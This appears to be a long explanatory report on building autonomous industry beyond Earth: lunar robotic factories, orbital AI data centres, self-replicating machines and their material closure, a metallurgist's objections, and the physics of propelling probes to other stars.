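Progress in robotics is harder to judge. The timetable came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to learn tasks by trial and error, as a mouse does, by 2030, and to reason abstractly by 2050. The model requires only the mouse-level ability. Software that plans a rover's route suggests that robots' reasoning is well ahead of schedule, but their manual skills have improved more slowly. The model assumes that one robot takes four weeks to assemble an average machine at the start and eight weeks by the end. If the robots were three times slower, the mass to be landed would rise from 41 tonnes to about 83, or the project would have to run six to eight years longer.

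The plan's weakest assumption seems to be that lunar industry could make its own electronics. If all chips came from Earth, the mass of imports would grow exponentially along with the industry, so the plan includes chipmaking machines by the fourth generation. A lithography machine for today's most advanced chips weighs 150 tonnes or more, about as much as the entire lunar industry in the cheap version of the plan. Older kinds are far lighter, and Metzger and colleagues call for only crude chips at first. But even crude chips require extremely pure silicon, dozens of chemicals and a very clean room, and the Moon is one of the dustiest places machines have visited.

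The model also barely covers breakdowns. It retires most equipment after each generation, which leaves some margin for failures, but it leaves out the work of diagnosing faults, such as finding out why a refinery has stopped. Metzger was more cautious in a follow-up, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), which calls the earlier model idealised and recommends doing the work beside a crewed lunar outpost. It estimates that the outpost and the industrial hardware together would take less than 30% of what the space station's partner nations spend on civil space programmes, with most of that going to the outpost.

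The leading plan for robotic industry works best with people nearby for the early years, in its main author's view. Thirteen years after he and his colleagues published the model, no space agency or company has landed the first set of machines.

### Data centres in orbit

The most ambitious industrial plans for space in 2026 would keep manufacturing on Earth. Several companies want to put computers for AI into orbit, where sunlight is almost continuous and they would face no local opposition.

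SpaceX has gone furthest on paper. On 30 January 2026 it applied to launch up to a million satellites, at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometres, and it called them a first step towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power. It also asked for exemption from the usual deadlines, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). (The FCC, or Federal Communications Commission, licenses American satellites.)

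The FCC approved SpaceX's plan for one million data center satellites on 25 November over objections from Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, whose concerns included the risk of collisions (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026). The approval covers altitudes from 500 to 1,002 kilometres, a narrower band than SpaceX requested (New Atlas, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX must deploy one satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035 and 500,000 by November 2038 (KSL, *US authorizes SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centers*). About 16,000 satellites are working in orbit today.

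Elon Musk presented SpaceX's first design for an AI data centre satellite, AI1, in June (Bloomberg, *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite*, 2026). It would measure 70 metres from tip to tip and supply its computers with an average of 120 kilowatts and a maximum of 150, according to *Starmind*, SpaceX's page named after the planned constellation. TechSpot compares the satellite to a single rack of servers and gives its altitude as 600 kilometres. SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per tonne implies a mass of about two tonnes.

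A million of these would supply about 120 gigawatts, around 3% of the world's average electricity generation, but none has flown. SpaceX hopes to launch the first in the third quarter of 2027 and is building a factory in Bastrop, Texas, to make thousands (Wall 2026, *Green light for Starmind*).

The hardware in orbit is much smaller:

- Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, in November 2025. It has answered questions with a small language model from Google and trained an even smaller one on the works of Shakespeare, according to the Czech financial site Patria.cz's *Malý krok pro člověka, velký skok pro AI?*.
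- China put a satellite called Supercomputing-1 into orbit in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*.
- Google's first prototype for its Suncatcher project launched on 1 October 2026, as announced by Beals (2026), in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*. It carries four of Google's AI chips and solar panels that give about one kilowatt. The chips had survived a proton beam on the ground, equivalent to five years of radiation in orbit, but Techno-Science's *Google sent its AI chips into orbit* found no published figures on their performance in space.

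Google describes Suncatcher as research. It plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links, and eventually to fly satellites in clusters of 81, each within a radius of one kilometre. Google estimates that this could become feasible around 2035 if launch prices fall to about $200 per kilogram, less than a seventh of today's lowest price.

SpaceX sounds more cautious in its legal documents than in its publicity. Before selling shares to the public in June, it told investors that its plans for computing in orbit and industry on the Moon "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). This is weak evidence that SpaceX expects to fail, because American law requires companies to list their risks and they tend to list everything. A more specific problem in the same filing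 is that SpaceX needs significantly more AI chips than it can get.

SpaceX's answer is Terafab, a chip factory it plans to build with Tesla, Musk's car company. The factory is meant to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power, about 50 times the world's output of AI chips when the partners announced the plan in March 2026. Ivliev reports that about 80% of the chips would go into orbit. According to Tom's Hardware, SpaceX acknowledges in its filing that Terafab may not succeed and that its partners, Tesla and the chipmaker Intel, have no obligation to stay.

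These satellites would greatly increase the industrial capacity of machines in space without extending their reach, since an altitude of 600 kilometres is less than 1/600 of the way to the Moon. They would also depend heavily on the ground. SpaceX told the FCC that they would need little maintenance, but they would have to be replaced as they wore out. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites last about five years. If these lasted as long, a constellation of a million would need 200,000 replacements a year, or nearly 550 a day. If the factories in Texas stopped, most of the constellation would stop working within a decade.

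### Would orbital computing lead to factories on the Moon?

SpaceX's longer-term plan includes manufacturing away from Earth. By Ivliev's account, factories on the Moon would make solar panels and radiators from local material, and a mass driver, a long track that accelerates cargo with magnets, would launch finished AI satellites into deep space. The stated scale is 500 to 1,000 terawatts of new satellites a year. At AI1's ratio of power to mass, even the lower figure would require about 7 billion tonnes of satellites, nearly four times the world's annual steel output. Lighter designs would reduce that, but the total would still be far greater than the 122 grams of oxygen made on Mars.

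Ivliev treats these projects as early signs of autonomous industry in space but does not predict that they will meet their targets. That seems fair, because orbital data centres would give companies a reason to build in bulk the cheap rockets and tough electronics that a lunar factory would also need.

Cheap rockets could also keep lunar industry dependent on Earth. Metzger and colleagues wanted parts to be made on the Moon because shipping them was so expensive. If launch prices fell to the $200 per kilogram Google hopes for, and each kilogram landed on the Moon required four in orbit, launching a kilogram of parts there would cost around $800. Many parts would then be cheaper to send than to make, and a company that cared only about profit might go on importing them indefinitely. Lunar industry could grow very large this way and still fail soon after deliveries stopped.

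### How independent is it now?

People still run off-Earth industry from the ground, and no part of it maintains itself. Dextre, a robot mounted outside the International Space Station, probably comes closest, since it can swap a failed unit for a spare without a spacewalk. But controllers on the ground direct it, and the spares come from Earth.

An industry without people on site looks achievable on the Moon, which is close enough for operators on Earth to run the robots. Mars is too far away for that, so robots there would need much better autonomy. In both places the industry would still need people on Earth to correct its plans when they went wrong and to send whatever it couldn't make. It would begin to maintain itself when a plant replaced a worn bearing or electrode with one it had made from local soil.

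## Could a machine build a complete copy of itself from local materials?

A lunar plant that replaced its own worn bearings and electrodes could outlast its supply of spares. To be a *self-replicating machine*, it would also have to make all its other parts, assemble them into a new plant and give that plant the same ability. A *self-replicating probe* is a spacecraft that travels to another planetary system and builds copies of itself there, which then travel on to others. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in the 1940s and 1950s that it is logically possible for a machine to copy itself. His proof does not cover mines, furnaces and chip factories, and most of the remaining doubt is about those.

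### A description used twice

Several old arguments hold that no machine could copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the record of a 1980 NASA summer study, lists some of them. One is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, as an assembly line makes cars. Another argument is that a machine needs a description of itself to build a copy. If the description is part of the machine, it must include a description of the description, which must include another, and so on without end.

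Von Neumann avoided the endless series with a machine that has four components. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, lists them in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022):

- The **constructor** turns raw material into whatever a set of instructions specifies.
- The **copier** duplicates a set of instructions without acting on them.
- The **controller** sends the instructions to the constructor or the copier.
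- The **description** specifies the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself.

The controller first gives the description to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The original controller then gives the same description to the copier, which duplicates it. Finally, the original controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches the machine on. The new machine has all four components and can repeat the process.

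The machine uses its description both as instructions and as text to copy, so the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an endless series. For example, a robot with a photocopier could have a manual that explains how to build a robot and a photocopier. The manual needs no chapter about itself, because the robot can photocopy it. Cells do much the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and duplicate when they divide. Von Neumann published his scheme in 1951, two years before biologists worked out the structure of DNA.

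He answers the argument about assembly lines by saying that the constructor is universal. Given a description and enough parts, it can build any machine made from a certain set of parts. If the constructor is made from those parts too, it can also build a copy of itself.

Von Neumann proved that a machine could build a complete copy of itself in an imaginary world, an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its four neighbours. According to Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, the simplest self-copying pattern is a box of 80 by 400 squares with a tail of 150,000 squares that holds the instructions for building the box. The box follows these instructions to turn the blank squares around it into a second box, then copies the tail and attaches the copy to the new box.

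Von Neumann left only an informal sketch of how a physical machine could copy itself. In it, a robot moves about in a sea of spare parts. It picks up a part and checks it against the instructions on its tape. If the part is the right one, the robot joins it to the copy; otherwise, it throws the part back. When the copy is complete, the robot duplicates its tape, installs the duplicate and starts the new robot.

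This sketch assumes that the parts are supplied ready-made. Freitas and Gilbreath show why that matters with the example of a robot that is complete except for a fuse. Another robot could "reproduce" by inserting the fuse, but the factory that made the other parts would have done all the real work. In the 1950s, Lionel Penrose and others built simple devices that copied themselves from ready-made pieces, and engineers have since built robots that assemble copies from prefabricated modules. RepRap, a 3D printer, prints many of its own plastic parts. None of these machines starts from raw materials such as rock. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) reports that mathematicians have formally proved that a self-replicating machine can exist, but that building one has turned out to be harder.

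### Closure and imported parts

*Closure* is the share of its own parts, by mass, that a manufacturing system can make. Engineers call the rest, which must be imported, "vitamins", because the human body also needs small amounts of substances it cannot make. Ellery divides closure into matter, energy and information, and a machine needs all three to keep copying itself indefinitely.

Closure of matter means that the machine gets every material, part and tool from its surroundings. This is easier with a short list of materials, because each additional material may require its own mine, chemical process and equipment, and the machine must also copy that equipment.

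Closure of energy means that the machine's power supply yields more energy than the machine uses for mining, refining and building, including building the next power supply. The power supply also limits how fast the machine can copy itself. If a 100-tonne factory uses 100 megajoules for each kilogram it makes, a figure between those for steel and aluminium on Earth, a copy takes 10 trillion joules. A one-megawatt power station would supply that in about four months. With the 64 kilowatts of Metzger and colleagues' first lunar machines, it would take five years.

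Closure of information means that the machine already has, or can work out, all the information it needs. A lunar factory could copy its hardware without this closure. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, describes an option in which the factory's computer only relays commands from workers on Earth, who would supply much of the necessary information. A probe at another star would have to solve its own problems, because radio signals from Earth would take years to reach it. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, the main challenge for the probe's software would be to adapt the design to the materials available there.

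The last few per cent of a factory's mass are important because they can limit how many copies it makes. For example, a 100-tonne seed factory with 96% closure can make 96 tonnes of each copy and needs 4 tonnes of imported parts. If it arrives with 40 tonnes of these parts, it can make ten copies. Growth then stops at eleven factories, or about three and a half doublings. The table gives the result for other levels of closure with the same stock.

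| Closure | Imported parts per copy | Copies from a 40-tonne stock | Doublings before growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 4 | 2.3 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 10 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 40 | 5.4 |
| 99.9% | 100 kilograms | 400 | 8.6 |
| 100% | None | No limit from imports | No limit from imports |

Cutting the imports needed per factory tenfold would let a fixed stock of parts support only about three more doublings, because each doubling needs twice as many imported parts as the one before. With full closure, 20 doublings would turn one seed into about a million factories totalling 100 million tonnes, provided they did not run short of ore or power. With 96% closure, the same growth would need 4 million tonnes of imports. Regular deliveries would allow the number of factories to keep growing, but only as fast as the parts arrived. Forty tonnes a year would add ten factories a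 year, however many already existed.

Closure by mass can also make a design look more self-sufficient than it is, because some of the hardest parts to make weigh very little. A factory that made everything except its computer chips might reach 99% closure by mass and still be unable to build one working robot without imported chips.

### Designs from 70 kilograms to 10 million tonnes

The 100-tonne seed comes from NASA's 1980 summer study. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a factory that would land on the Moon, use only local materials and known processes, and grow until it could make products and copies of itself. People on Earth could reprogram it and improve each new version.

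The team assumed a mass of 100 tonnes rather than calculating how much copying requires. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, they chose that figure partly because NASA could plausibly land that much on the Moon. Peter Marinko (2026) says in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* that the study assumed closure of about 90 to 96%, with the rest coming from Earth. The team hoped to find the gaps and eliminate them one at a time. This can take a long time because each machine that fills a gap has parts that must also be made.

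Another calculation from the period shows the advantage of copying. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that a working group considered making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon for satellites that would generate 500 gigawatts. A single 100-ton plant that could not copy itself would need 6,000 years. If the number of plants could double every year, an optimistic rate chosen here for illustration, there would be 1,024 after ten years, and they could finish the job in another six.

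Robert Freitas's 1980 design for an interstellar machine is much larger. It has a mass of 10.7 million tonnes at launch, including about 10.1 million tonnes of fusion fuel. The ship accelerates for four years to 12% of the speed of light, coasts for 43 years to Barnard's Star, and brakes for another four. A 443-tonne seed then lands on a moon of a giant planet.

The seed spends 500 years building a factory, which then produces a new ship every 500 years. *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration* uses the same schedule. Each ship has a mass of 560,000 tonnes without fuel, more than 1,200 times that of the seed, so the factory would have to produce over 1,100 tonnes of spacecraft a year. Balloons in the planet's atmosphere would collect about 20,000 tonnes of helium-3 and deuterium a year for fuel.

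Freitas based the ship on Daedalus, a British design for an uncrewed starship, but the Daedalus plans did not specify the materials for everything he needed. He filled the gaps with figures for what American industry consumed in the early and mid-1970s, after removing items such as the carbon black in car tyres. The result is an inventory of chemical elements, which he says is not a blueprint.

In Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Galaxy* (2022), the workforce would include 13 kinds of robot, among them miners, chemists, metallurgists, assemblers and repairers. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) likewise treats a self-replicating probe as a collection of different machines that together can reproduce the whole collection. People often instead picture one compact machine that does everything, like a bacterium.

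At the other extreme, *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) proposes a probe of about 70 kilograms, with a central section the size of a very large suitcase. It would work among the asteroids and copy only part of itself. A robotic arm would scoop up metal powder from one kind of asteroid and carbon-rich material from another. The probe would mix them into a metal clay and print parts with a 5-kilogram, 50-watt printer, and the arm would assemble the parts.

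This probe makes the mechanical structures, connectors and antenna for each copy, while the computers, sensors, solar cells and motor wiring come from Earth. It makes 47 kilograms of each copy and imports 23, a closure of just under 70%. Borgue and Hein acknowledge that copying ends when the imported parts run out. They also limit the probe to the Solar System because it needs sunlight for power, and asteroids contain very little nuclear fuel.

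Copying saves little mass at this level of closure. Borgue and Hein estimate that an ordinary probe without the copying equipment would weigh 25 kilograms, so sending the imported parts for another copy instead would save just 2 kilograms. At that rate, the first probe would have to make about 23 copies to offset the 45 kilograms of extra equipment it carries. They expect benefits for missions that need more than about a dozen probes, which looks optimistic unless closure rises well above 70%. Most of what the probe makes is equipment for making more probes, which is of no use for photographing asteroids.

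### From lunar rock to motors and electronics

Ellery wants to raise closure by redesigning the machines. A robot arm, a digger and a printer are all arrangements of electric motors controlled by electronics. He argues that a factory able to make motors and electronics from local rock could make all the robots it needed. He therefore looks for the shortest list of materials that would suffice, and for processes that use few chemicals and recycle them.

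Computer chips would be the hardest part of such a factory to make, so Ellery proposes using vacuum tubes instead. A tube controls a stream of electrons between metal electrodes inside an evacuated glass or ceramic case. It needs few materials, including tungsten, nickel and an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt. But tubes are bulky. ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, used about 18,000 of them and weighed roughly 27 tonnes, while a modern chip has billions of transistors. To use fewer tubes, Ellery would arrange them as analogue neural networks, circuits that compute with continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros.

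His group's hardware in 2022 was a collection of demonstrations:

- It had built a small electric motor from 3D-printed parts. The motor had wound coils, and people did some of the assembly by hand.
- It had melted aluminium alloy with a lens that concentrates light and laid the molten metal directly on silicone plastic, a step towards printing wire and insulation together.
- It had combined an earlier printed motor with printed gears and two hinged panels to show a simple form of self-assembly.

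A printer that could melt metal, extrude silicone, mill surfaces and assemble parts was still under construction. The group had not yet printed a vacuum tube. Ellery writes that the motor's materials could potentially come from space, but that is far from making a motor from imitation lunar soil.

Ellery called self-replicating probes "imminent" in the title of an earlier paper, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) still describes the technology as a near-term capability. The demonstrations support the weaker claim that several difficult parts may be easier to make than they look. A factory also needs equipment that cannot be built from motors and electronics alone, such as chemical reactors, and the motors themselves need pure metal, good bearings and insulated wire. Ellery has proposed separate chemical processes for making these materials, but much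 depends on whether they would work together in a factory small enough to send.

### A metallurgist's objections

Marinko, who has spent his career in industrial process engineering, thinks enthusiasts have focused on the wrong problems. They worry about engines and artificial intelligence, but cover manufacturing in a sentence about mining local material and building a copy. In an essay published on 10 July 2026 on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, he asks how each material would reach the assembly robots. The essay is not a peer-reviewed study.

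He says that digging up an asteroid is fairly easy but concentrating its useful minerals is not. Processing plants on Earth let heavy grains sink through water or make chosen minerals float in froth. These methods need gravity, water and air, which an asteroid largely lacks. Magnets and electric charges can separate grains without them, but nobody has shown either working at industrial scale in near-weightlessness, and both work poorly on fine dust that clings and carries a charge.

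A furnace needs a lining of refractory material, which withstands great heat and chemical attack, but making that lining requires a hot furnace. A factory would have to start this cycle with untreated rock. It would also have to recover its gases and water, because it could not easily replace what leaked away.

An electric cable needs insulation as well as copper. On Earth the insulation is nearly always plastic, which the petrochemical industry makes from carbon that living things concentrated over hundreds of millions of years. Glass, mica and ceramics also insulate, but they are brittle and heavy, and applying them to fine wire requires different methods.

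Marinko considers semiconductors harder still. A modern chip factory uses tens of thousands of specialised inputs, and he doubts that anyone could shrink it into a 500-kilogram probe or even NASA's 100-tonne seed. He also names precision bearings and sensors among the missing few per cent. (A probe would have to survive the voyage as well, which is a separate problem.)

None of these objections rests on a law of physics. Marinko instead compares how fast a machine can rebuild its whole chain of production from raw rock with how fast it wears out. He asks for a process flowsheet, which tracks every input, output and recycled chemical, for even one product, such as an iron part made from asteroid rock. He knows of none that works without supplies from Earth.

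### How far the replies go

Marinko answered readers' replies on 13 July in *What the Comments Taught Me* (Marinko, 2026). His objection about concentrating ore seems the weakest of the four. Several readers suggested spinning the equipment to create artificial gravity, and some asteroids contain water. A spinning plant that recycled its water could therefore use familiar methods, although the factory would also have to copy the spinning machinery and the water system.

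Readers also pointed out that carbonaceous chondrites, meteorites that probably come from the most common type of asteroid, are 3 to 5% organic material. Comets have more, and Saturn's moon Titan is rich in it. Marinko accepts that carbon is not scarce in space, but the factory would still have to gather it from a large amount of rock that contains only a few per cent. If it could, Ellery's silicone plastics would be promising for insulation. They are flexible, resist radiation and need less carbon than ordinary plastics because silicon forms much of their structure. Making them also takes hydrogen chloride, which Ellery's scheme recycles, so the scheme's closure depends on how little of it escapes.

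To avoid furnace linings, two readers proposed melting metal without a container. A coil carrying alternating current can heat a lump of metal and hold it in place magnetically. Marinko concedes that this would work for melting and casting the nickel-iron that some asteroids contain. It would use more power than a lined furnace, because a lining also keeps heat in. The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, and molten iron can lose up to about 600 kilowatts per square metre. One of the readers, Alex Tolley, also suggested a reflective shell to send the heat back. Marinko agrees that energy is probably plentiful near a star, so he does not base his case on the extra power needed.

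Much of the iron in asteroids is bound to oxygen, however, and removing the oxygen requires a hot, chemically aggressive process in a closed vessel. Marinko suggested doing this without melting anything, through powder metallurgy. Steelmakers can turn solid iron oxide into iron powder, press the powder into shape and heat it until the grains fuse. The Swedish company Höganäs has made metal powder this way for decades. The process needs no crucible, but it does need long, lined furnaces filled with hydrogen or carbon monoxide.

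Ellery's chemical scheme includes a cooler way to process metal that is already free of oxygen. Carbon monoxide reacts with nickel at about 55°C to form a gas, which the factory can draw off and break down into pure nickel. Iron reacts at 175°C and 100 atmospheres. This separates and purifies the metals without gravity or a furnace, though it requires strong pressure vessels. For oxides, Ellery would use electrolysis in molten salt at 900 to 1,000°C, which is still hot and corrosive but well below the 1,500°C or more needed to melt iron. The lining problem therefore looks smaller than Marinko first suggested, and he now accepts one reader's estimate that a decade or two of development might solve it.

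Purifying metal may be harder than heating it. If iron and molten rock freeze together in weak gravity, tiny specks of rock stay in the metal. According to Marinko, a single speck a thousandth of a millimetre across can start a crack in a loaded bearing.

He makes no concessions on semiconductors, and the reader with experience in that industry agreed that they are the hardest problem. Vacuum tubes might replace them, but Ellery's group had not printed one by 2022. A machine that used tubes would also have far less computing power for its mass than one that used chips, which is a serious drawback for a probe that must work without help.

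Another approach, suggested by a reader, Randy Chung, is for a probe to make crude tools first and use them to make better ones, as people did with stone, bronze and steel. A factory that grew by 1% a day would double in 70 days. Metzger and colleagues' plan for the Moon follows the same idea, but Earth would supply the electronics until the later stages. Marinko takes the suggestion seriously, but replies that people had a planet with concentrated ores, water and air, while a probe would have none of these to start with. The growth rate also assumes that the factory can already make all its parts. If it imports 1% of them, it stops growing when the stock runs out. Marinko wants to know how many stages there would be and how much mass, energy and time each would need.

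Tolley also proposed a way to do without full closure. A mother factory would travel from star to star and use local materials to build probes that could not copy themselves. Marinko calls this a good idea but says it confirms his central point, because the factory would still carry the parts it could not make and would eventually run out of them. The number of probes it could build equals its stock of imported parts divided by the number each probe needs.

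That number could still be large. A new 100-tonne factory with 96% closure needs 4 tonnes of imports, whereas a small probe might need only a kilogram of chips and sensors. A 40-tonne stock would be enough for 40,000 probes, if the mother factory kept working that long. That might satisfy a civilisation that wanted to explore many stars, even though the growth would eventually stop.

Marinko wants to replace the argument with a detailed inventory. In his Project Hephaistos, he plans to design a virtual self-replicating probe and publish two lists, one of every component the probe cannot make, with its mass, and one of the problems he has set aside. (Astronomers use the same name for an unrelated search for Dyson spheres, hypothetical swarms of solar collectors around stars.) He promised to describe the mission in a later post, but none seems to have appeared. Until somebody draws up such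 an inventory, we cannot tell from his doubts or Ellery's confidence how large a fully closed factory would have to be.

### The argument from living cells

Living things show that self-replication is possible. A cyanobacterium is a few thousandths of a millimetre across and builds copies of itself from water, air, dissolved minerals and sunlight, all of which it gets from its surroundings. Several of Marinko's readers asked why machines could not do what cells have done for billions of years.

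Marinko replies that life shows what closure actually requires. A cell makes no ball bearings or pure silicon, and it lives in water, which brings it materials and carries away waste. Living things tolerate errors, lose many of their offspring and adapt through selection over immense periods. A probe has to build a particular device to fixed tolerances within decades. Engineers could send microbes instead, but they would then be founding a biosphere whose evolution they could not control.

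I think he is right about the product but wrong about cells in one respect. He claims that biology gave up precision and speed. Evolution took billions of years to produce the cell, but the bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions and makes roughly one mistake per billion letters when it copies its DNA. The cell is limited by its tools, which assemble molecules in water and do not cast steel or wind motor coils.

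Marinko also argues that machines need far more information than living things. Researchers who mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain in 2024 collected 1.4 petabytes of images, while the human genome fits into about a gigabyte. An embryo develops its brain without carrying a complete map of it, but he thinks a machine would have to carry its full specification. This seems the least convincing part of his case, because machine designs also repeat parts, and a short program can specify a million identical solar cells. Storing the design would add little mass, although making new memory chips from local rock would be very hard.

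Tolley suggested combining the two approaches in a probe that was partly alive. Miners on Earth already use bacteria to dissolve copper out of ore, and engineered cells might concentrate metals or make plastics for an asteroid factory. The cells would need warm water and protection from radiation, and they would not make the electronics, but they could do some of the chemistry that Marinko considers hardest to shrink.

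Cells prove that a very small system can have full closure, but not that a factory making motors and computers on schedule can have it. Human industry is closer to such a factory, because it builds its own mines, furnaces and chip plants to exact tolerances and replaces them as they wear out. But it takes up much of a planet, produces nearly two billion tonnes of steel a year and employs billions of people. A self-replicating machine would have to combine the closure of a cell with the output of an economy, and be light enough for a rocket to launch.

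Engineers could start testing this on Earth at modest cost. They could seal a small factory in a vacuum chamber, supply it with electricity and imitation asteroid rock, and see whether it could make one working electric motor, including the wire insulation.

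## Could machines arrive at other stars in working order?

A self-replicating probe must reach another star before it can copy itself there. At Voyager 1's speed, the trip to Proxima Centauri would take about 75,000 years. Getting there in 50 years would require a speed of 25,000 kilometres a second, or 8.5% of the speed of light (Bailer-Jones, 2026, *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*), which is about 1,500 times Voyager 1's speed. A faster probe would have less time to wear out, but it would need much more energy, and collisions with dust would be more dangerous.

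### Energy

The kinetic energy of a moving object is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. Doubling the mass doubles the energy, but doubling the speed quadruples it.

A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed has 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, which a large power station generates in about half a day. Ivliev uses this example to argue that an industrial civilisation could easily supply the energy to send many such probes. A 100-tonne seed factory at 10% of light speed has 4.5 × 10¹⁹ joules, a million times as much. The world uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year from all sources, so one launch would take at least four weeks of that supply. At 1% of light speed, the same factory would need less than seven hours of it.

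### The rocket equation

A rocket speeds up by throwing propellant backwards. At first, most of its effort goes into moving propellant that it will burn later, so the amount it needs rises very steeply with speed:

Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*M*₀ / *M*₁)

Here Δ*v* is the change in the rocket's speed, *v*ₑ is the speed of its exhaust, *M*₀ is its starting mass and *M*₁ is its mass once the propellant is gone. The mass ratio is *M*₀ divided by *M*₁.

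Hydrogen and oxygen, about the best chemical propellants, give an exhaust speed of 4.5 kilometres a second. A rocket with a mass ratio of 20, more than most real rockets have, would gain 13.5 kilometres a second. A rocket using the same propellants to reach 10% of light speed would need a mass ratio with about 2,900 digits.

Nuclear reactions release roughly ten million times as much energy per kilogram as chemical reactions. Bailer-Jones calculates that if all of this energy went into the exhaust, the exhaust would leave at about 5% of light speed. If a real fusion engine managed 3%, a rocket would need a mass ratio of about 28 to reach 10% of light speed. Stopping would require the same change in speed again, which squares the mass ratio to about 790, because the rocket has to accelerate all the propellant it will later use for braking.

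The table uses the equation with an exhaust speed of 3% of light speed. It leaves out the time spent speeding up and slowing down. The 100 tonnes include the engine and empty tanks.

| Cruising speed (share of light speed) | Years to Proxima Centauri | Mass ratio to fly past | Mass ratio to stop | Starting mass to stop with 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 425 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 195 tonnes |
| 3% | 142 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 740 tonnes |
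| 5% | 85 | 5.3 | 28 | 2,800 tonnes |
| 10% | 43 | 28 | 790 | 79,000 tonnes |

A rocket with a starting mass of 2,800 tonnes could either carry 100 tonnes past Proxima Centauri after 43 years or bring them to a stop there after 85. A scientist might accept a flyby of only a few hours, but a seed factory has to stop because it can't mine an asteroid that it passes at thousands of kilometres a second.

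### Nuclear engines

Engineers have tested one kind of nuclear rocket. In the American NERVA programme of the 1960s, a reactor heated hydrogen, which escaped through a nozzle. The engine had to stay below about 3,000 kelvin to avoid melting, which limited the exhaust to about 10 kilometres a second, little more than twice the speed of chemical exhaust.

A fission-fragment rocket would avoid this limit by using the pieces of split atoms as its exhaust. The pieces carry an electric charge, so magnets can steer them out of the back. One design has a 110-tonne engine and an exhaust speed of 1.7% of light speed, but its thrust is very weak. Bailer-Jones estimates that it would take about a thousand years to reach Proxima Centauri, on rather optimistic assumptions.

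Project Orion, an American programme from the same period as NERVA, planned to propel a ship by setting off small nuclear bombs behind it and catching the blast on a thick plate. Its engineers tested the idea with conventional explosives, but the nuclear test ban treaty led to its cancellation. In 1968 the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had worked on Orion, estimated that a starship of this type could reach about 3% of light speed.

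Daedalus, the British design that Freitas later adapted, replaced the bombs with pellets of fusion fuel and would have ignited 250 of them a second for four years. It would have weighed over 50,000 tonnes, nearly all of it fuel, and carried 450 tonnes past Barnard's Star at 12% of light speed without stopping.

Fusion research is a long way from this. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it. But such experiments have released only about one ten-thousandth of the energy per pellet that Daedalus would need. The laboratory also fired just one or two pellets a day, while Daedalus would fire more than 21 million a day. The fuel would be hard to obtain too, because it includes helium-3, which is very rare on Earth.

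### Sails pushed by lasers

A laser sail carries no engine or fuel. Instead, a laser beam sent from home pushes the sail as the light reflects off it. The push is very weak. A gigawatt of light exerts 6.7 newtons, about the weight of a 700-gram object on Earth.

A light sail that reaches 10% of light speed ends up with only about a tenth of the energy that hit it, because most stays in the reflected light. Pushing 100 tonnes to that speed would therefore take 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules of light, about nine months of the world's energy use, so designers plan for craft that weigh grams.

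The beam also spreads as it travels, so it has to accelerate the sail quickly. Bailer-Jones considers a 10-gram sail and a one-megawatt laser, about the most powerful that can run for long periods. The laser would need nearly 500 days to deliver enough energy for 8.5% of light speed, but most of its light would be missing the sail long before then. A workable system would need roughly 100 gigawatts, a group of telescopes about a kilometre across, and a push lasting minutes.

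The sail must be extremely light and absorb almost none of the laser light. A Russian news report, *Скорость света на 20%* (July 2026), described a prototype from the University of Pennsylvania, Caltech and UCLA. It is a layer of molybdenum disulphide between two layers of aluminium oxide, with a honeycomb pattern that stiffens it. It weighs less than a gram per square metre, reflects more than half of the laser light and absorbs less than 4%.

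But absorbing 4% would be far too much. In a 100-gigawatt beam, a sail five metres wide would then take in about 200 megawatts per square metre, more than three times what a square metre of the Sun's surface gives off. The engineers plan to work next on heat resistance and on making larger pieces.

### Breakthrough Starshot

Breakthrough Starshot is the best-known plan for a laser sail. The billionaire Yuri Milner announced it in 2016 and pledged $100 million for early research.

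In the current design, a mothership in space releases sails about five metres wide, each carrying roughly a gram of instruments. About 100 million small lasers on the ground combine into one 100-gigawatt beam, and a laser on a satellite is used to measure and correct for turbulence in the air. The beam pushes each sail for about ten minutes, until it reaches 20% of light speed. About 20 years later the sail passes Alpha Centauri, the group of three stars that includes Proxima. The goal is to send back 100 kilobytes of data, about as much as one small photograph (Benford 2026, *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)*). The signal would be so weak that even this might take decades to arrive in full.

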